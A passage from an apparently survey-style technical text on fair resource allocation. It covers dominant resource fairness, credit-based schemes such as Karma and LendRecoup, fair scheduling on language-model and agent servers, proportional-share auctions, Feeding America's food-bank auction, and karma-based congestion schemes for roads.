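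Parkes and colleagues extended the guarantees to users who do not need every resource or who contributed different amounts, and proved that no group of users can lie in a way that benefits all its members. These results assume that users can run fractions of tasks. If users can run only whole tasks, no strategy-proof rule can both avoid waste and guarantee everyone at least what an equal split would give.

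Under DRF, adding resources to the cluster can leave a user worse off. If the operator in the example doubles the memory to 36 GB, each of A's tasks takes a smaller fraction of it, so DRF gives A more tasks. A's tasks rise from 3 to 4.5, using processors that B had, and B's fall from 2 to 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that no rule can prevent this while also avoiding waste and ensuring that each user does at least as well as under an equal split.

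### The cost in total output

DRF left 4 GB idle in the standard example, but a market would use everything. If each user started with half of each resource and traded at prices that balanced supply and demand, A would run 4.09 tasks and B 1.64. This is also the proportionally fair allocation. But B could falsely claim to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, which would raise its own tasks to 1.8 and reduce A's to 3.6.

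The loss can be much larger. Suppose a cluster has two resources and 100 users. One user needs only the first resource, another needs only the second, and the other 98 need both equally. If output is the sum of all dominant shares, the maximum is 2, reached when the first two users each get all of the resource they need. Under DRF, each user gets a dominant share of 1/99, for a total of 1.01, so the price of fairness is 49%. With m resources and enough users, the total can fall to about 1/m of the maximum.

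Parkes and colleagues proved that any rule that protects the equal split, prevents envy or is strategy-proof can also lose this much in the worst case, even if it has only one of these properties. A cluster operator who wants the maximum total therefore has to give up all three guarantees.

### Fair in every round, unfair over time

DRF allocates resources based only on users' current needs, as does max-min fairness for a single resource. But those needs vary a great deal over time. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) found in records from Google and the database company Snowflake that the standard deviation of demand was at least half the mean for 40 to 70% of users.

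In one example, three users share six units of memory for five rounds, and each wants ten units in total. In the first three rounds, A wants 3, 3 and 0, B wants 2, 0 and 3, and C wants 1, 0 and 0, and everyone gets what they want. C needs nine units in the last two rounds, but A and B each want at least two per round, so max-min fairness gives everyone two per round. The five-round totals are 10 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. C let the others use its share when it didn't need it and got nothing in return. Among n users with the same average demand, the ratio of one user's total to another's can grow in proportion to n.

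### Karma

Karma keeps an account of such favours in credits, an idea that food banks and road planners have also tried. It works as follows:

- Each user can always have a fixed fraction of its fair share. The rest of the fair share goes into a pool, together with any guaranteed units that users do not want.
- In each round, users get one free credit for every unit of their fair share that goes into the pool by default. They get another for each unwanted guaranteed unit that someone else uses.
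- A unit from the pool costs one credit. If the pool is too small for everyone, the next unit goes to the user with the most credits.

In the example, the fair share is two units. Suppose half of it is guaranteed and each user starts with six credits.

| Round | Units for A, B, C | Credits afterwards for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
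| 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |

By round 4, C has far more credits than the others and gets all three units in the pool. Each user ends with eight units. The total is 24, the same as under max-min fairness, so equalizing the users' totals over time does not reduce throughput here.

Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma on a shared memory cache in Amazon's cloud, using the recorded demands of 100 Snowflake users over 900 one-second rounds. Data that did not fit in a user's share of the cache came from storage that was 50 to 100 times slower.

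| | Fixed equal shares | Max-min each round | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest user throughput divided by lowest | 7.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Total throughput, relative to fixed shares | 1 | 1.4 | About 1.4 |

The best-off user received four times as much memory as the worst-off under max-min fairness, and 1.5 times as much under Karma. Memory use was about 95% under both rules. A smaller guarantee made long-run totals more equal, but it gives users less protection in any one round.

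### Asking for less than you need

Karma is strategy-proof only in a limited sense. Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that a user can never increase the total it can use by asking for more than it needs. The user spends credits on the unneeded units, which gives other users better claims later. A user also cannot gain in the current round by misreporting its needs in that round, a property called online strategy-proofness.

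A user can, however, gain by asking for too little, because giving up units now gives it a better claim later, when units may be harder to get. The gain is at most 50% for one user and 100% for a group that colludes. To be sure of a gain, the user must know everyone's future demands. With n users, a wrong guess about those demands can divide the user's total by (n + 2)/2, which is 3 for four users.

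These proofs cover only the version of Karma with no guaranteed share, while the experiments used a guarantee of one half. The proofs also assume that nobody runs out of credits, which the designers ensure by giving everyone a very large starting balance.

### Credit fairness

Karma's free credits can also hurt a user who never borrowed anything. Suppose two users each contribute one unit per round and have no guaranteed share. A wants one unit in each of three rounds, while B wants nothing in the first two and two units in the third. In each of the first two rounds, A uses only its own unit but still spends a credit, while B saves its free credits. In round 3, B has more credits and gets both units. A ends with two units, although it would have had three without sharing.

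Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, define a property that excludes this. A rule is credit fair if some system of credits can account for its decisions under these conditions:

- Users who take less than they contributed never lose credits, and those who take more never gain any.
- Users earn at least one credit for each of their units that others needed and used.
- The total number of credits never grows.
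- Users who are not in debt can always have as much as they contribute per round. Those in debt can have at least that amount minus the debt.
- Nobody gets more than their contribution plus their credits while someone else with unmet demand gets less than theirs.

The LendRecoup rule first meets each user's demand up to its contribution plus its credits, then gives what is left to the users who have received least so far. Suppose three users contribute one unit each per round. The first two want two units in each of three rounds, while the third wants nothing until round 3 and then wants six. Max-min fairness gives them totals of 4, 4 and 1 units. Under LendRecoup, the third user has earned two credits by round 3 and can claim all three units in that round, so each user gets a total of 3 units.

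The next table compares the rules. Not sharing means that users always keep their own units, even idle ones.

| Rule | No waste | Strategy-proof | Nobody loses by sharing | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sharing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-min each round | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Karma with a partial guarantee or none | Yes | No | No | No |
| Karma with a full guarantee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
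| LendRecoup | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No row has "Yes" in every column. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule that treats users alike can be non-wasteful, strategy-proof and credit fair all at once. In their proof, a user gets four units over five rounds if it reports its needs honestly. If it hides its need for one unit in the first round, it loses that unit but gets half a unit more in the second round and one more in the fifth, for a total of 4.5.

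The liar gains less than it seems if sharing continues. The honest user would still have one credit after round 5, while the liar has half a credit. The liar has therefore received early an extra half unit that it could have claimed later, and whether the gain lasts depends on whether the honest user could ever have spent that credit. LendRecoup is online strategy-proof, like Karma, but Zahedi and Freeman do not give a limit on what a user could gain by planning ahead.

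A simulation of 50 users over 500 rounds used demand records from a Google cluster. None of the four rules tested wastes resources, so total use was the same under all of them. About 36% of users did worse under Karma with a guarantee of one half than they would have without sharing, though the worst-off lost only about 4%. Nobody did worse under LendRecoup or max-min fairness.

Karma was better at evening out what users received per unit contributed. By that measure, the worst-off user got 41% of the median under Karma, 26% under LendRecoup and 8% under max-min fairness. An operator has to choose between protecting each user's own contribution and bringing totals closer together. The simulated users were always honest, so these figures don't include any effects of gaming.

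### Counting tokens on a language-model server

Companies that run language models face the same problem with their servers. The simplest rule is to serve requests in order of arrival, but this lets one heavy user delay everyone else. Many companies therefore limit each user's requests per minute, but this also turns work away when the server has spare capacity.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapts fair queueing to servers that run language models. Giving each user the same number of requests would be unfair, because a user whose requests contain 2,000 tokens each would get ten times as much service as one whose requests contain 200. The paper's Virtual Token Counter adds up the tokens each user has sent and received, with more weight on output tokens because they take longer to process. When the server has room, it starts a request from the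 user with the lowest count. The counts rise as the model writes, because the length of an answer isn't known in advance.

Under the scheduler, the gap in service between two users who always have requests waiting provably stays below a fixed limit, which is at most twice the best possible one. Unlike Karma, the scheduler raises a returning user's count so that idle time earns no priority. This prevents a user from saving up claims and then flooding the server, but someone who rarely uses the service gets nothing for leaving capacity to others.

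Token counts also don't measure how much one request slows others. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and a long request slows every step for the short ones beside it. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) treats this slowdown as an externality, a burden that one user imposes on others. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single count can represent both fairness to users and hardware use, and keeps a separate counter for each.

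### Duru: measuring delay instead of tokens

AI agents make the problem harder because one task can require hundreds of calls to a model, and the delays add up. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how far each agent has fallen behind. Its measure, normalised slowdown, divides the service an agent was entitled to under equal sharing by the work the server has completed for it. Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes of processing and always shares one worker with three others. Under equal sharing, its work would take 40 minutes. If it takes 60, the agent's score is 1.5.

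Serving agents efficiently can make these scores very uneven. An agent's text grows with each call, and the server can save time by keeping earlier calculations for that agent in memory. While the agent waits for a tool, such as a software test, those calculations occupy memory that other agents need. Continuum, a scheduler that keeps them in memory, reached 1.5 and 3.5 times the throughput of first-come, first-served on two sets of recorded sessions. But as more agents shared the server, the slowdown that only 1% of agents exceeded rose from 2.7 to 22.9 in one set and from 3.5 to 25.5 in the other. This is close to capture, because agents already in memory hold the server while others wait.

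Duru, the system that Lee and colleagues built, gives priority to the agents with the highest scores. If such an agent does not fit in memory, a smaller one can go first. But once a waiting agent's score reaches a threshold, Duru admits it even if this exceeds the memory budget. The paper calls this threshold α, which is unrelated to alpha-fairness. A lower threshold admits agents sooner but forces the server to discard and repeat more calculations, which can eventually reduce both throughput and fairness. A threshold of 1, the score for an exactly fair share, worked well in all the workloads tested.

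The main test covered 15 combinations of model, hardware and recorded agent sessions. The baseline scheduler limited how many agents were in memory and served requests in order of arrival.

| Model | Hardware | Recorded sessions | Fairness | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | AMD and NVIDIA | All three sets | Better | Higher |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | AMD | AgentX | Better | Higher |
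| Qwen3-Coder-30B | AMD | Azure, TraceLab | Better | Slightly lower |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | NVIDIA | TraceLab, AgentX | Better | Slightly lower |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | NVIDIA | Azure | Worse | About the same |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AMD | All three sets | Better | Largely unchanged |

Fairness is measured here by the slowdown that only 1% of agents exceed. This slowdown fell by 44% on average, while throughput ranged from 92% to 127% of the baseline. In some cases both improved, which suggests that the baseline had not reached the hardware's limit, so the trade-off between throughput and fairness did not yet apply.

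Fairness fell in only one case, where agents often added long new texts for the model to process. Processing them slowed the answers the server was generating for other agents. Duru can change which agents wait, but it can't prevent agents that are already running from slowing each other in this way.

In simulations of 8 to 256 processors with the same number of agents per processor, fairness could get worse as the cluster grew, because agents tended to stay with the machine that held their earlier calculations even when it was overloaded. Duru's advantage generally increased with cluster size.

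### When users learn the rule

Over many rounds, users can learn what a scheduler rewards. The most obvious strategy is to exaggerate demand, which the better rules make useless. *Karma*'s experiments included users who always asked for at least their fair share, even when they didn't need it. When these users switched to honest requests, the fraction of their demand that the system met rose by 17 to 60%. For several resources, *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) proves that exaggerating demand never benefits a user under a version of DRF that takes past allocations into account. Users can also get any gain from misreporting the proportions of resources they need by asking for too little.

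Asking for too little is harder to learn because the user loses something immediately and gains, if at all, several rounds later. A learner that judges each request by its immediate result, like the no-regret queues that Gaitonde and Tardos studied, would reject it. A more far-sighted learner might find it worthwhile when demand is regular, as with large jobs that run every night. The experiments with Karma, LendRecoup and Duru did not include learning users, so they do not show how often this would happen or how much other users would lose.

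Users can also exploit the account system. Karma gives newcomers the average number of credits, so anyone with a lower balance would gain by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Duru measures slowdown directly instead of relying on users' reports, and it counts an agent and all its helpers as one. But a user who starts several separate agents for one job gets several shares, just as opening more connections gets a larger share of an Internet link. An operator can prevent both tricks only by tying accounts to real people or organisations.

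## Bids and credits: link capacity, food banks and congested roads

A cluster scheduler has to rely on what users report about their needs. An auction gives users a reason not to exaggerate, because those who ask for more must spend more, either in money or in credits that have no value outside the auction.

### A price for a share of a link

In 1997, Frank Kelly proposed a simple auction in which users pay what they bid and share a link's capacity in proportion to their bids. If two users bid $3 and $1, they get three quarters and one quarter of the capacity. Both pay the same price per unit of capacity, which is the sum of the bids divided by the link's total capacity.

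If users treat this price as fixed, each buys capacity until one more unit is worth its price. Since they all face the same price, one more unit is worth the same to everyone who buys any, and moving capacity between them cannot raise the total value. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove Kelly's result that such an outcome always exists if each extra unit is worth no more to a user than the one before.

The auction gives proportional fairness when values are logarithmic. If a user values a share x at θ ln x and the whole link costs P, a bid of b earns

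θ ln(b/P) − b

This is largest at b = θ, whatever the price. Users with the same θ therefore bid the same and get equal shares, and the auction maximises the sum of the logarithms of the shares.

With other values, the total can be highest when one bidder captures the whole link. Suppose A would pay up to 1 for the whole link and B up to 0.5, and each values a share in proportion to its size. If both treat the price as fixed, A bids 1 and gets everything, while B bids nothing. The total value is 1, the highest possible.

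### When bidders anticipate the price

A large bidder may notice that raising its bid also raises the price. If a user values the link at v and the other bids add up to S, a bid of b earns

v · b/(b + S) − b

Setting the derivative to zero gives v(1 − x) = P, where x is the user's share and P is the sum of all bids. The factor 1 − x comes from the user lowering its bid to keep the price down. A user with a larger share lowers its bid more, because a higher price applies to everything it buys.

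For A and B, the conditions are 1 − x = P and 0.5x = P, where x is A's share. A therefore gets 2/3 of the link and B gets 1/3, with bids of 2/9 and 1/9. The total value is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83, so strategic bidding loses 17% of the maximum. It also raises Jain's index from 0.5 to 0.9. Both users are better off after their payments, but the link owner's revenue falls from 1 to 1/3.

Adding more users like B reduces the total value further. With ten of them, A gets 52% of the link and the total is 0.76. As their number grows, A's share approaches one half and the total approaches 0.75.

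Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value at equilibrium never falls below three quarters of the maximum, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. A short argument gives the same bound when value is proportional to capacity. Let the highest value be 1 and let x be the share of the user who has it, so that P = 1 − x. For every other user with a share, v(1 − share) = P, so v is at least 1 − x. These users hold 1 − x of the link between them, and the total value is therefore at least

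x + (1 − x)²

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The same bound holds for a network in which users bid separately on each link.

Other auctions avoid this loss. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, users report how much they value every possible share, and each pays for the loss it causes the others. A would get the whole link and pay 0.5, the value B loses. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) points out that Kelly's auction is much simpler and needs far less information, since each user submits a single number. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) describes several auctions that also use one number per user and have no efficiency loss at equilibrium, as long as every user's budget covers the bid it wants to make.

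### Bidders that learn

The equilibrium analysis assumes that users know one another's values. Real bidders may know only their own value and the past sums of bids, and have to learn what to bid.

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) explains that no-regret learning in auctions guarantees, in general, only that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint bidding in which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid throughout, and it may be quite different from a Nash equilibrium.

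Kelly's auction has stronger guarantees. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that if bidders' values are proportional to the capacity they receive and all of them use no-regret algorithms, each one's average payoff approaches its payoff at the Nash equilibrium. Simpler learners can also get close to the equilibrium quickly. If A and B both start by bidding 0.1 and then repeatedly choose the best reply to the other's last bid, they bid 0.223 and 0.110 after three rounds, compared with equilibrium bids of 0.222 and 0.111.

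Ben Mazziane and colleagues proved that bids converge for logarithmic values under three learning rules, if all bidders use the same rule. One rule chooses the best reply to the last round, and the other two are no-regret methods that adjust bids in small steps. In simulations where bidders used two different rules, bids sometimes did not settle at the equilibrium, but average payoffs stayed close to their equilibrium levels.

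Even when bidders reach the equilibrium, the allocation may not be proportionally fair. In their main application, mobile operators bid for bandwidth on behalf of their customers, and an operator with N customers values a share x at N ln x. Suppose one operator has three customers and another has one. If both treated the price as fixed, they would get 75% and 25% of the bandwidth, or 25% per customer. At the Nash equilibrium they get 63% and 37%, so each of the larger operator's customers has 21% and the smaller operator's only customer has 37%.

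### Who can afford to bid

These results measure value by what users are willing to pay, which depends on their wealth as well as their need. In the first example, B may need the link as badly as A but have less money. An auction that maximises total value in this sense can therefore favour the rich.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this objection has held back pricing. The economist William Vickrey devised congestion pricing for New York in 1952, but Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025. By then, opposition had reduced the planned peak charge from $15 to $9. Critics of toll lanes on American highways call them "Lexus lanes". In the United States, public support for net neutrality grew out of a similar dispute over whether Internet providers could charge websites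 different prices for bandwidth.

One response is to let people bid with an artificial currency that they cannot buy. The organiser decides how much of it each participant receives, so bids can reflect what participants want most without depending on how rich they are.

### Feeding America's auction

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, has used an artificial currency since 2005. Prendergast, who helped design the system, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

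Before 2005, food banks waited in a queue. Their positions depended on how much food they had received relative to their Goal Factor, a measure of the number of poor people in their area. When a truckload arrived, the charity offered it to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to answer. If the food bank refused, the load still counted as food it had received.

The queue gave each food bank about the same weight of food per client, as its designers intended. But the charity supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks received, and it did not know what they already had. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, whose warehouse was already full of them. It could also offer each load to only a few food banks before the food spoiled or the donor lost patience.

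Its replacement, the Choice System, works as follows:

- Each food bank receives a budget of "shares" in proportion to its Goal Factor. It cannot exchange them for money.
- Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid.
- Each night, the charity returns the day's spending to all food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. If they spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 1% of the total Goal Factor gets 100.
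- Bids can be as low as −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting food that nobody wants.
- Smaller food banks can borrow shares, and several food banks can bid together and split a load.
- Food banks can sell their own surplus food for shares.

Many directors were wary of a market. One member of the design committee told Prendergast that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets, but later became one of the system's strongest supporters. Twenty years after the system began, Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reported that the auctions still ran twice a day.

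### What changed after 2005

The auctions showed how much food banks' needs differed. A pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. The queue had counted a pound of each the same.

Prendergast divides food banks into the "food rich", which bought more expensive food than average, and the "food poor", which bought less. Compared with the old even mix, the food poor received 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food. They could get more of both because the food rich left many shares unspent, which lowered prices. These labels are based on what food banks bought, not how poor their clients were, so the figures do not directly show that the poorest areas gained.

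*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) compares food banks by size instead. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Prendergast estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that collecting food from nearby saved another $16 million.

Supply also rose by more than 50 million pounds in the auction's first year, compared with the 200 to 220 million pounds a year that the charity had allocated under the queue. Surplus food that food banks sold to one another accounts for about 12 million pounds a year of the increase. The auction may have encouraged outside donors too, since it found takers faster and paid food banks to collect unpopular loads.

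A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of this growth the auction caused, because no similar group of food banks kept the queue. Hurricane Katrina struck two months after the auction began and may have increased donations by itself. The comparison is more convincing about which food banks received which food, since the old rule gave every food bank about the same mix per client. But valuing the new allocation requires assuming that food banks bid for what their clients need.

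To avoid comparing different years, Altmann's *Choice by Design* fits a model of food banks' needs and storage costs to their bids from 2014 to 2017, then uses the model to simulate the old queue. The auction's gain over the queue was equivalent to giving food banks 32.7% more food. It left 87.9% of food banks better off on average, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount.

In the simulated queue, food banks did not know when the next offer would come, so they were about three times as willing to accept a load and took food that others needed more. Altmann attributes 36% of the auction's gain to letting food banks show how much they want a load and 48% to offering many loads at once. These figures depend on the model, which had to infer how much food each warehouse held.

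Prendergast cites two conditions that helped the system succeed. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares soon finds something worth buying. Food banks also expect to take part indefinitely, which gives them a reason to save.

### Karma on a congested road

Commuters also use the same resource day after day. Asking them each morning how urgent their trip is would not work, because everyone would claim the greatest urgency. Elokda and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland, which implies that a one-off rule without money cannot be both strategy-proof and efficient unless it picks people at random and gives them their favourite outcome. Repeated use can avoid this limit, because a person who uses the road today can give up some access later.

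*Karma*, the computing scheme, uses credits in this way but always charges one credit per unit. *CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) proposes an auction for roads. The scheme divides a congested road into a slow lane and a fast lane that always flows freely. Each commuter chooses a departure time and bids for the fast lane in karma, a credit that nobody can buy or sell. The highest bidders for each time get in, up to the lane's capacity. They give up the karma they bid, and at the end of the day the system divides the total equally among all commuters.

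Suppose ten commuters share a fast lane with room for two, and the winners each bid 5 karma. Each of the ten then receives 1 karma, so the winners end the day with 4 less and the others with 1 more. Spending karma on an ordinary day therefore leaves a commuter with less for an urgent one.

The analysis uses a stationary Nash equilibrium, made up of a strategy and a distribution of karma balances. The strategy tells commuters when to leave and how much to bid, given their urgency and balance. When everyone follows it, no commuter can gain by switching to another strategy, and the distribution of balances stays the same from day to day. Elokda and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists for a slightly smoothed version of the lane rule, but not that it is unique.

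In one simulation, 9,000 commuters shared a road that carries 60 cars a minute, 12 of them in the fast lane. On one day in five, each commuter's time was worth six times as much as usual. At equilibrium, commuters generally saved karma credits on ordinary days and won the fast lane on urgent ones. Compared with no scheme, average queuing fell by 20% and delays, weighted by urgency, fell by 30%. The best possible toll on the fast lane had almost the same effect.

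The toll and karma give different results when some people have more money. In another simulation, urgency never changed, but the 20% of commuters with high incomes valued their time six times as highly as the rest did.

| Scheme | Average queuing, low income (minutes) | Average queuing, high income (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 37 | About 37 |
| Toll | About 37 | 0 |
| Karma | About 30 | About 30 |

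With the toll, high-income commuters captured the fast lane and the others gained nothing. With karma, both groups had the same access.

Whether the toll or karma is more efficient here depends on how one compares people's time. Elokda and colleagues measure each person's urgency relative to that person's own average, so an hour counts the same for rich and poor. By that measure, their formulas imply both schemes cut the average cost of delays by 10%. If an hour of a high-income commuter's time counts six times as much, the toll cuts the total cost by 30%, while karma cuts it by only 10%.

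Elokda and colleagues therefore judge karma by long-run Nash welfare, the product of users' long-run rewards. Maximising this product is the same as achieving proportional fairness over time, and they show that karma equilibria do this in many settings.

The CARMA analysis also includes a proof that if all commuters want to arrive at the same time, every one of them does better than with no scheme. Commuters who travel when the road is empty never need to bid and could eventually collect all the karma. In a simulation, capping balances at three times the average prevented this with almost no effect on traffic. Returning more karma to people who leave very early or very late reduced queuing by a further 36% compared with the toll.

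### Testing karma with people

These equilibria assume that commuters plan far ahead and bid almost perfectly. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people could use such a scheme. They recruited 400 people online and put them in 20 groups of 20.

In each of 50 rounds, the program paired participants at random and told each one privately how urgent their need was. The higher bidder won points equal to their own urgency and paid the bid, which the program shared among the group. In half the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the others, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Participants earned more money for higher scores.

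In 19 of the 20 groups, scores were higher than random allocation would have produced on average. The average gain was about 5% in the groups where urgency was 1 or 5, and 10% in the others. If the more urgent person in each pair had always won, the gains would have been 33% and 50% respectively. The theoretical equilibrium nearly reaches these levels, but participants achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Their main mistake was bidding too much when their need was not urgent.

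Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants did better than under random allocation. They compared people of the same rank, for example the second-lowest tenth in the experiment with the second-lowest tenth in simulations of random allocation, so the figure does not mean that 90% beat the score they could have expected from chance. The typical person in the second-lowest tenth of the experiment scored 13% below that expected score, compared with 20% below in the simulations. Most of those who dropped out were in the lowest tenth, and the program entered bids of zero for them.

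Limiting participants to a choice between bidding nothing and bidding half their karma worked about as well as letting them bid any amount. A simple interface might therefore be enough on a real road. But the participants played an abstract game for less than an hour, and commuters would have much longer to learn or lose interest.

### Equal budgets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar auction for AI agents that act on behalf of people. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

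The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" for fair division. An auction passes if no agent would prefer another's resources and unspent currency to its own. Equal budgets guarantee this when all agents face the same prices, treat those prices as fixed and choose well, because each agent could have bought what any other agent did.

An auction between agents of unequal skill can fail the test. Suppose two agents have 10 credits each and bid for two identical server slots, and each winner pays its own bid. If the first bids 8 and the second bids 3, both get a slot, but the first has 2 credits left and the second has 7. The first agent's user would prefer the second agent's outcome.

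Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better or get more out of the same resources, and that people without agents would need some other form of representation. Feeding America offered to bid for food banks that found the auction difficult, but food banks used this service only when a director was on holiday.

Equal budgets also ignore differences in users' needs, whereas Feeding America gives larger budgets to food banks that serve more poor people. To do the same for AI agents, an operator would have to measure need in a way that users could not exaggerate.

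The proposal includes no tests of its design. The research on learning bidders covers simple algorithms that bid for one resource, and the karma experiment involved people. Neither shows whether language-model agents would save credits for urgent tasks, or how much users with weaker agents would lose.
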